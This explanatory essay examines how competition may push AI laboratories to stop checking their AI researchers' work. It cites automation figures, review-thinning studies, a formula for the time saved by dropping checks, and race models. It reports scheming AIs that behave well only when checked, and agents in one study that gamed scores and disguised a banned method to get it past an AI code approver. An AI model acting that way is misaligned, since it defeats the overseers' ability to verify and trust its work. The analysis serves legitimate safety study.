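# Race pressure on AI laboratories to trust their AI researchers too early

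## What deferring to AI researchers means, and how far laboratories have gone

Deferring to AI researchers means acting on an AI system's research or judgment without humans checking it well enough to catch serious errors. An AI researcher here is an AI system that plans, runs and interprets research on AI, whether to make models more capable or safer. Laboratories such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, already use such systems to help build their next models. The systems can produce work faster than people can read it, so each laboratory has to decide how much of that work to act on unchecked.

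Suppose a laboratory's model finishes 2,000 research tasks a day, and a competent person needs an hour to check each one properly. Checking everything would take 250 people working eight hours a day. If the laboratory can spare only fifty, it can check a fifth of the tasks properly, spend twelve minutes on each, slow the model to the pace of its reviewers, or use the results without checking them. Slowing the model delays the research, so a laboratory that expects a rival to overtake it during the delay has a reason to stop checking, regardless of how good the model's research is.

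The twelve-minute option formally keeps a human in charge of everything, but a reviewer who approves work she has no time to understand has already deferred. Whether a laboratory is deferring depends on how good its checks are, and very little on whether a person must sign off on each result.

Verification means checking whether an AI system's research is sound and whether the system itself is trustworthy. Staff can often check the research by re-running an experiment, but checking the system is harder. An aligned system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, while a scheming system hides aims of its own while appearing to cooperate. If a system is merely careless, it makes much the same mistakes whether or not anyone is looking, so staff can check a sample of its work and judge the rest from that. But a scheming system would do good work wherever it expected a check, so the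 sample would mislead them.

### Degrees of deferral

In February 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set a high bar for what counts as deferring to AIs in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* Under his definition, the AIs do "virtually all of the work to develop more capable and aligned successor AIs", manage dangers from outside the laboratory, and make the strategic decisions. In full deferral, the laboratory uses and trusts the AI for everything. It has also lost control, in the sense that its staff would be in trouble if the AI turned out to be seeking power.

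Both conditions vary by degree. At the cautious end, staff assume the AI is scheming as cleverly as it can and design safeguards that would still hold. Partial deferral lies between this and full deference, with a laboratory deferring on some tasks while humans check the rest. For instance, it might let its model write data-processing code without review, while a person still reads every change to the training of the next model. Greenblatt thinks that deferring task by task "will probably be important well before full deference", and this is the form of deferral that matters for judging laboratories now.

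Full deferral requires an AI that is not scheming and that does good work on messy, conceptually confusing problems where nobody can grade the answer. Greenblatt calls part of what this takes wisdom, by which he means sound judgment even in fields with poor feedback or none. His post mostly assumes that the model isn't scheming and doesn't behave differently when it notices it is being tested, though he says avoiding scheming is a large fraction of the whole difficulty. A laboratory that used his post as a checklist would therefore also need checks for these two problems, which would probably make a longer list.

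Given a choice, he would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, since weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. He also thinks a laboratory in a great hurry may have no better option than full deferral, an argument that needs separate testing.

### Three ways to hand over safety work

Safety researchers distinguish three ways a laboratory could hand its remaining safety work to an AI system, based on the job it gives the system.

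In a one-time handoff, a laboratory gives an AI model the whole job. It might give its best model a year's computing budget and tell it to work out how to build a far more capable system safely, and then build it. The staff don't step in again until the new system is finished. They get only one attempt, and they have to judge beforehand whether the model is fit for work that nobody has ever done.

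In an iterated handoff, the system's job is to produce a trustworthy successor and pass the work on. Model A trains model B, searches it for hidden aims and hands over the work if it finds none, and B later does the same for model C. Each step is smaller than in a one-time handoff, because A has to judge only a system somewhat more capable than itself. But a flaw that A misses passes to later models. Such a chain would correct itself if the first AIs were good enough that each generation left the next one better aligned and wiser, a condition Redwood Research calls a "Basin of Good Deference". Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this exists, but much less sure how hard it is to reach. He also points out that making the next handover go well is itself open-ended work whose results humans cannot check effectively. The first handover therefore needs the most careful verification,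 because it is the last one humans can judge for themselves.

The third arrangement uses the AI as an adviser on whether the laboratory should trust it. For example, before the staff stop reviewing a model's safety experiments, they ask the model whether they should stop. It goes through a year of past reviews, runs new tests on itself and reports that it now makes fewer errors than the reviewers do, except on one type of experiment, which it recommends they keep reviewing. The staff can then raise specific objections and check in the logs how the model dealt with them, which is much less work than reading everything. But a scheming model would recommend that the staff trust it, and even an honest one may overlook considerations that the staff would not know to ask about. The laboratory can therefore rely on the advice only to the extent that it has independent grounds for thinking the model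 honest.

A laboratory could combine these arrangements, for example by asking for the adviser's opinion before each step of an iterated handoff. Whichever it chooses, it should compare the AI with the people it would replace. The AI should be more capable than they are at everything the job involves, and at least as trustworthy for as long as the job lasts. Capability is easier to test. For instance, staff could remove a year's published safety research from a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers it. Success would be good evidence that the model is capable, but almost no evidence that it is trustworthy.

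### Why trust in one kind of research spreads to the other

Laboratories distinguish alignment research, which aims to make systems reliably do what people intend, from capabilities research, which aims to make them more able. Human staff tend to work on one or the other, but the same AI model can write training code, run experiments and interpret results for both. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 covers both kinds of research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the goal as an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment".

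Suppose a laboratory trusts its AI researchers with capabilities research but not with alignment research. It lets them redesign the next model's training without review, reasoning that benchmark scores will show whether the redesign worked. The scores do show whether the new model is more capable, but training also shapes the model's goals, and capability benchmarks would not reveal a change in those. The humans who study the new model's alignment then have to work on a model that nobody on the staff fully understands.

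Trust limited to alignment research spreads just as easily to decisions about capabilities. The AI researchers examine the new model and report that it is safe to use, and the laboratory accepts the report without checking it. Because that report allows the new model to start building its successor, the staff have in effect let the AI decide whether capabilities work goes ahead. Greenblatt's list of what a fully trusted AI must do well includes this decision about when to advance capabilities.

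Evidence that a model can be trusted is also easier to gather for some kinds of research than for others. Capabilities work includes many tasks with clear answers, on which a model can build a long record of success. Alignment research includes more conceptual problems, on which its record is thin or impossible to score. A laboratory under pressure will be tempted to extend its confidence from capabilities work to alignment research. Anyone assessing such a laboratory should therefore ask whether its evidence of reliability comes from the same kinds of tasks on which it has stopped checking the model's work.

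Humans may still make the strategic choices for a while. Redwood Research describes a stage at which they do so because AIs are not yet good at strategy, though Greenblatt expects human thinking to become uncompetitive quickly after that. He also thinks alignment work gains more from extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, than capabilities work does. An abundance of AI labour could therefore favour safety, but only in a laboratory that chose to use that labour for alignment.

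### How far deferral had gone by late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measures of how much research their AI systems do, and both say that humans still direct the work. Neither company claims anything like full deferral.

Anthropic released an index of research automation in September 2026. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company grades its work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while humans only supervise. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, and was fully autonomous on none of it.

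To produce these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. Claude was therefore assessing its own role in the work, and it is hard to know which way that biases the result. The rise from under 1% to 26% looks too large for grading error alone to explain. But some of it may come from where the cut-off falls, since modestly looser supervision across many similar tasks could move all of them from AL3 to AL4 within a few months.

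A deeper limitation is that the index measures who does the work, whereas deferral depends on who checks it and how well. A laboratory has not deferred if an expert supervisor reads everything Claude produces on an AL4 task, but it may well have deferred if a hurried reviewer does little checking before approving a task that Claude and an engineer did together.

Anthropic's figures on oversight are more relevant. One monitoring system inspects the actions of AI agents before they take effect. In August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or roughly one in 47,000. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. The fifty or so with the highest priority go to a human, about one in 2,000 of those flagged. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, though, so they could easily miss unsound research. Catching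 that falls to the staff who set the tasks, and the figures don't show how closely they read the results.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude writes much of it while the engineer directs and reviews. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figure is a better measure of how much code engineers have to review. Engineers who type less have more time to read, but they probably don't read eight times as much code with the same care.

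In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the stage of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a human to intervene. The next stage is the automated AI researcher, due by March 2028. OpenAI's definition describes what a system can do, whatever share of the research it does, while Anthropic's index describes how much of the company's work a system does, so the two measures can't be used to rank the laboratories.

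In November 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published newer figures in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The commentator thezvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the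 current speed-up.

That speed-up is possible with little autonomy. Anthropic's staff told METR that it came mainly from AI assisting people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life". This is consistent with Anthropic's own index, whose top level is empty.

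The employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR finds such reports hard to interpret. In a May review, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic survey more people, change how it frames its questions and offer finer-grained answers. If employees feel twelve times as productive while the company's models improve only twice as fast, they are either overestimating or producing a great deal that does not speed up the models. In both cases, the amount of output that needs checking has presumably risen. The models behind these gains are also unreleased, and three of them finished training between July and October 2026,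 so outside researchers cannot test the systems that Anthropic relies on most.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public account of itself with its private one. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, the level at which its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires extra measures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold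 had not been crossed in July. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

Within days, Anthropic adopted a version of that view. On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering, it announced that it had met the threshold, which its policy sets at twice the baseline pace of progress. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's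 research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold, but Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 is close to that.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the decision, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The defence has some merit, since publishing the method behind a speed-up could well spread it. But competition between laboratories, which may push them to defer too early, also gives them a reason to withhold the evidence that would show whether they have done so.

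In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that as it uses Claude to accelerate its own work it "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where people may find them difficult to understand and control. Its policy for that stage is to record all critical development activity and have AI systems search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or other AIs. AI systems would then be doing some of the verification, and humans would have little time to check it.

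## Working out how much time is saved by dropping human checks

Dropping human checks speeds up a project by a larger factor as AI researchers get faster, because the checks take as long as ever while the rest of the work takes less time. Suppose a project takes a research team 100 days, including ten days of checking: reading code, re-running experiments and arguing about whether the results support the conclusion. Without the checks, the team would finish in 90 days, about 1.1 times as fast, and few managers would risk a serious error for so small a gain.

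Now suppose AI researchers do the other 90 days of work twenty times as fast, in 4.5 days, but people still need ten days for the checks. The project takes 14.5 days with checks and 4.5 without, so dropping them makes it about 3.2 times as fast. If the AI researchers work 500 times as fast, their part takes less than a fifth of a day, and dropping the checks makes the project about 57 times as fast.

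The checks add ten days in every case. But in ten days the team could finish about two more unchecked projects at the lower speed, and more than fifty at the higher one.

Let a project's original time be 1, v the share of it spent on human checks, and k the speedup on everything else. The checks still take v, while the rest now takes (1 − v)/k. So the project takes v + (1 − v)/k with checks and (1 − v)/k without them. Dividing the first time by the second gives the gain from dropping the checks, 1 + vk/(1 − v). For a fixed v, this gain keeps growing with k.

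If v is a tenth, a laboratory that keeps its checks can never work more than ten times as fast as it originally did, however good its AI researchers become. Moving from k = 20 to k = 500 would shorten its projects by only about 30%, while a laboratory without checks would become 25 times faster. Some people treat this limit as an argument against human oversight altogether, which needs to be tested separately. Anthropic calls the limit Amdahl's law, after the rule in computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace, and reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

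If better tools let staff check five times as fast, the ten days of checking become two, and the gain from dropping the checks at k = 20 falls from 3.2 times to 1.4. If checking sped up exactly as much as the research did, the gain would stay at 1.1 for any k. The temptation to drop the checks therefore depends on how far checking speed lags behind research speed, and a laboratory can reduce it by spending money on verification.

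### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that everything except checking speeds up, but training runs are limited by computing power and do not finish sooner because an AI researcher thinks faster. Suppose 30 of the 100 days are spent waiting for experiments. At k = 20, the project then takes 43 days with checks and 33 without, so dropping the checks makes it 1.3 times as fast. However large k is, this speedup cannot exceed 1.33. The table gives the results for a 100-day project with ten days of checks.

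| Speedup on everything else | Days with checks | Days without | Gain from dropping checks | Gain if checking is five times faster | Gain if experiments take a fixed 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 | 45 | 1.2 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 20 times | 14.5 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 500 times | 10.2 | 0.2 | 57 | 12 | 1.3 |

A laboratory short of computing power has much less to gain from dropping its checks, because it would still have to wait for experiments to run. The gain is smaller still if staff can check one project while the experiments for another are running. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists computing power as a limit that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. It also predicts that the tasks AI does worst will take up more of researchers' time. Any human work besides checking, such as choosing what to study, limits the gain just as slow experiments do.

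The formula also ignores the time lost later to errors. In the example, checks take ten days per project. If one unchecked project in ten contained a serious error, skipping the checks would save time only if each error took less than 100 days to fix. When AI researchers can find and fix errors themselves, repairs take less time as they get faster. But an error in a model's training may mean training the model again, which uses scarce computing power, and staff may never detect it. So as AI improves, the argument that checks are worth the time they take gets weaker for ordinary bugs but stays strong for flaws that end up inside a model.

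The speedups of 20 and 500 are illustrations, but 20 is plausible for some tasks. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These figures measure how fast the code runs, not how fast Claude works, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups in real training. Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that AIs about as capable as the best human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's overall research seems to have sped up only about twofold, and at that speed the formula gives a gain of about 1.2.

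### Where checking is already the slow step

Human checks can weaken long before the formula predicts a large gain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the codebase. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

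The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise reflects changes across the whole company. A more cautious method compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusts for the general trend using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. It puts output at 1.46 times the earlier level.

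Reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that received a review with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept writing about three such reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful reading, and most of the extra pull requests got a quick approval or an AI review.

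If checks had taken a tenth of the time at this company, it would have had little reason to drop them, according to the formula. But the formula models a single project going through its checks, and this company's reviewers faced a growing queue. The company could end up dropping checks by producing more code without adding enough reviewers, even if nobody decided that checks weren't worth the time.

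The company saw no obvious harm. Developers were no more likely to undo their changes after adopting AI, and they did not seem to follow AI-written changes with more bug fixes. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss outages, slow-building defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also made business software, was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on what its engineers could spend on the tools. An AI laboratory that looked only at similar measures might not notice if reducing its checks caused harm.

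Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects, and AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment, so the share of unread changes is probably below 61%. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted pull requests that people had made with AI drew no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found more code and fewer human comments per line in leading open-source AI projects, with far fewer still on code from automated accounts.

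Laboratories can afford more reviewers than most open-source projects, but their staff describe similar changes. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said staff had no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another's work. Others at the company may read more, but the volume of agent work alone makes these two remarks believable. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. A researcher who did nothing but review would have about two and a half hours for each eight hours of agent work.

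Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed code change. When Anthropic tested the tool on past bugs, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of those behind incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so the tool looks like a useful addition to human review. But because the test covered only bugs that people had missed, it doesn't show how many of the bugs people do catch would get past the tool. A laboratory would need to know that before using it to replace its reviewers.

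### What unchecked research is worth

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something close to full delegation of a research project. They used the central questions of two human-written papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days on each question, with $3,000 of model usage, extra computing power for experiments and access to the web. A co-author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

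The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote two complete papers. Reviewers rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had to find a way to detect when the data a model receives has changed. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would, which its reviewer called a "huge leap".

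A laboratory that acted on the second paper without checking it might have given up a line of research and never discovered the mistake, because people rarely run further experiments on an idea they believe has failed. A false negative can set a laboratory back much longer than a bug that crashes a program, even though it looks like finished work.

Both agents also had AI reviewers, which caught many of the same flaws as the human experts. But the AI reviewers mixed the fatal flaws in with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents' reviewing tool never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds. It may have recognised bad research, or it may be a tool that would reject any paper, since there was no good paper to test it on.

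Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers also knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues reran one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its Codex software and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may well do better, and the team plans to test some.

The same Claude model did much better on problems that a computer could score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested it on ten known failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. The team kept a further benchmark hidden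 from the agents to check that the improvements were real, and the top-scoring method improved the model on it for all ten failures.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts and keep the best, while the people had one try each. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans build the benchmarks, let AI search for promising methods, and then refine what it finds.

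Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating, and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data, or disguised a banned method to get it past the AI system that approved their code. None of the methods reported in the paper came from a cheating attempt. But the agents didn't try very hard to hide their cheating, so 2.4% may understate how often a more determined system would cheat.

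People did a lot of checking in this experiment, but they did most of it beforehand. They chose and tested the benchmarks, kept one hidden and wrote the rules, and a computer then applied those checks to every method with little extra work. People therefore spent very little checking time per result, and by the formula, a laboratory in that position gains little from dropping its checks.

In OpenAI's everyday research, people still do much of their checking while the work is going on. They stepped in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, with success judged by an AI classifier. Some of those tasks would presumably have failed if nobody had been watching, though an intervention could also be a small change of plan. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, so the figures leave out much of the work that is hardest to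 judge.

### Why conceptual work is likelier to lose its checks

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), separates crisp research tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Making training code run faster is crisp. Deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe is fuzzy. The paper is most concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. It argues that alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research, because nobody can safely release a powerful model to find out whether it will do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge what the results imply about the risk of serious harm.

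Combining the results is itself a fuzzy task. Suppose a model passes five safety tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model one time in five. If the tests fail independently, a dangerous model would pass them all about once in 3,000 tries. If they share a blind spot, it would pass them all once in five tries. Each test result could be correct while the overall conclusion was badly wrong. An AI that had designed all five tests might well give them the same blind spot, and Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if the AI is not scheming.

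The formula shows why a laboratory under pressure would be tempted to drop human checks on conceptual work first. A computer can score a training method, so checking it gets faster along with the research. But a person has to think through a conceptual argument, and can't do that much faster than before. If reading and debating take 30% of the time on a conceptual project, dropping them at k = 20 makes the project nearly ten times as fast. Where scoring is automatic, dropping the human checks might make a project only 1.1 times as fast. Agents can also be very fast at conceptual work without being good at it. In the Kirgis experiment, they took six days to produce papers on questions that had taken the human authors months.

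The harm from dropping the checks would also be harder to see. A training method that doesn't work will lower a score that somebody is watching, but a mistaken argument that a model is safe may have no effect until the model does something harmful, and by then the laboratory may have used that model to build the next one. Human reviewers may not find many errors either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training AI on human approval leaves behind the errors that people are least likely to notice. A manager could see that months of reviews had found almost nothing and conclude that they were a waste of time.

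That manager would have a point if human checks on this work caught nothing, but then the laboratory would have no sound basis for believing the research, and dropping the checks would only hide that. The Kirgis result suggests that experts who know a question well can still recognise bad work on it, at least when the flaws are obvious.

So far, most public evidence of reduced human checks concerns code. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its coding agents write, and that people still judge which results to pursue. Laboratories have a clear incentive to drop checks on conceptual work, but there is little evidence either way on whether they have begun to.

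### Signs that a laboratory is thinning its checks

An assessor with access to a laboratory's records could look first at how often human reviewers write comments. At He's company, the share of changes with any human review fell by about a quarter, but the share with a written comment fell by nearly half. A count of approvals would have missed most of that decline. The assessor should also compare the growth in output with the growth in the number of reviewers, and find out what happens to the changes that nobody has time to read.

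Review times are also useful, but faster reviews are not necessarily an improvement. The company's AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than other pull requests to get from first human review to acceptance. The company then began sending many changes through AI review and automatic approval, which cut the wait for human reviewers. If reviews suddenly speed up while output rises and the number of reviewers doesn't, people have probably stopped reading some of the work.

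A fall in the number of corrections is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often for a year, and treats this as evidence that Claude writes code that works. But engineers who had stopped paying attention would also correct it less. Anthropic's measure of success has the same weakness, because it counts a session as successful if Claude clearly finished the task without needing corrections. Another Claude model makes that judgement.

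The assessor could settle this by testing the reviewers, for example by planting errors in AI-written work and seeing how many they catch. Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", in which independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If the staff can't explain it, they have to stop developing it until they can. Under the proposal, a team can share the knowledge, and nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does when nobody in the field knows. According to the same paper, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes any measure of whether staff understand the work, or says what level of automation would make it slow down.

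People outside the laboratory have much less to go on, but staff sometimes describe their working methods in public. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, has described a series of steps in adopting AI and placed Anthropic on the third, "pushing toward 4". On the third step, AI reviews the work and people intervene only when something unusual comes up. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands of them run at once. Outsiders could reasonably ask which kinds of research Anthropic handles this way, and whether they include safety research.

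For conceptual research, the most revealing figure may be how often reviewers reject an AI's conclusions. Experts rejected both papers in the Kirgis experiment. A lower rejection rate would not be surprising now, since models have improved and laboratories may choose easier questions. But a laboratory whose reviewers accept nearly everything should be able to show that its AI researchers have become that good, because the acceptance rate would be just as high if nobody were reading the work.

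## Estimating the pressure from rival laboratories

The time a laboratory saves by dropping its checks is worth more if a rival could overtake it in that time. Race pressure is anything that makes a laboratory expect to lose if it spends longer on verification than its rivals do. Economists and philosophers have modelled the part of this pressure that comes from rivals. Their models show that it depends heavily on how much the laboratory minds losing and on what it believes its rivals are doing, but they don't give its strength for any particular laboratory.

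### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

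A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that team. At enmity 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Let n be the number of teams, e their enmity and μ the maximum capability. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But its own AI is now riskier, so it loses ε in the one race in n that it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and if this exceeds 1, teams take every precaution. With two teams,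 full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

A small cut in safety improves a team's chances of winning by the same amount however many teams are racing. But a team in a crowded race seldom wins, so its own carelessness seldom has consequences for it.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability and when they know every team's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at full enmity, with μ = 2.

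| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it finds that it is weak, but it can't react to a close race because it doesn't know the race is close. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but it has to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the runner-up's enmity toward the leader. The runner-up does better by overtaking if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader keeps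 its safety down to Δ/e. If a team leads a bitter rival (e = 1) by 0.2, its safety level is only 0.2.

Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than skimping, extra teams make the race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that took risks. And when enmity is low and skimping matters a lot, the race is safer if teams know everybody's capability than if they know only their own, though it is still safest if they know no team's capability.

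In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams knew almost nothing, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Laboratories now see one another's benchmark scores whenever a model comes out, so the two right-hand columns of the table describe their situation better. But the result concerns information about capability. In the model, teams choose their safety levels once and cannot observe one another's precautions and respond to them. Openness between laboratories might help by letting them do so.

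### Two laboratories deciding whether to verify

A smaller example is closer to the decision laboratories face. Two equal laboratories, A and B, must each choose between verifying their AI researchers' work and deferring to them early. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one defers early, it wins 90% of the time. A win ends in catastrophe 5% of the time if the winner verified and 25% of the time if it deferred early. Each laboratory values its own safe win at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and its rival's safe win at w. In the terms of the 2013 model, w is 1 minus enmity.

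If A defers and B verifies, A wins safely 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5% of the time and B wins safely 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. This combination is worth 0.675 + 0.095w to A. The same arithmetic gives A's value for every other combination.

| | B verifies | B defers early |
|---|---|---|
| A verifies | 0.475 + 0.475w | 0.095 + 0.675w |
| A defers early | 0.675 + 0.095w | 0.375 + 0.375w |

If B verifies, A does better by deferring when 0.675 + 0.095w > 0.475 + 0.475w, or 0.2 > 0.38w, so w must be below about 0.53. If B defers, A does better by deferring too when 0.375 + 0.375w > 0.095 + 0.675w, or 0.28 > 0.3w, so w must be below about 0.93.

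When w is below 0.53, A should defer whatever B does. A laboratory in this range minds losing so much that it would defer even with proof that its rival was verifying, since a careful rival is easier to beat. B reasons the same way, so both defer and end up worse off than if both had verified. At w = 0.3, each gets 0.49 instead of 0.62, and the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 5%. If A verified while B deferred, B would usually win and the chance of catastrophe would still be 23%.

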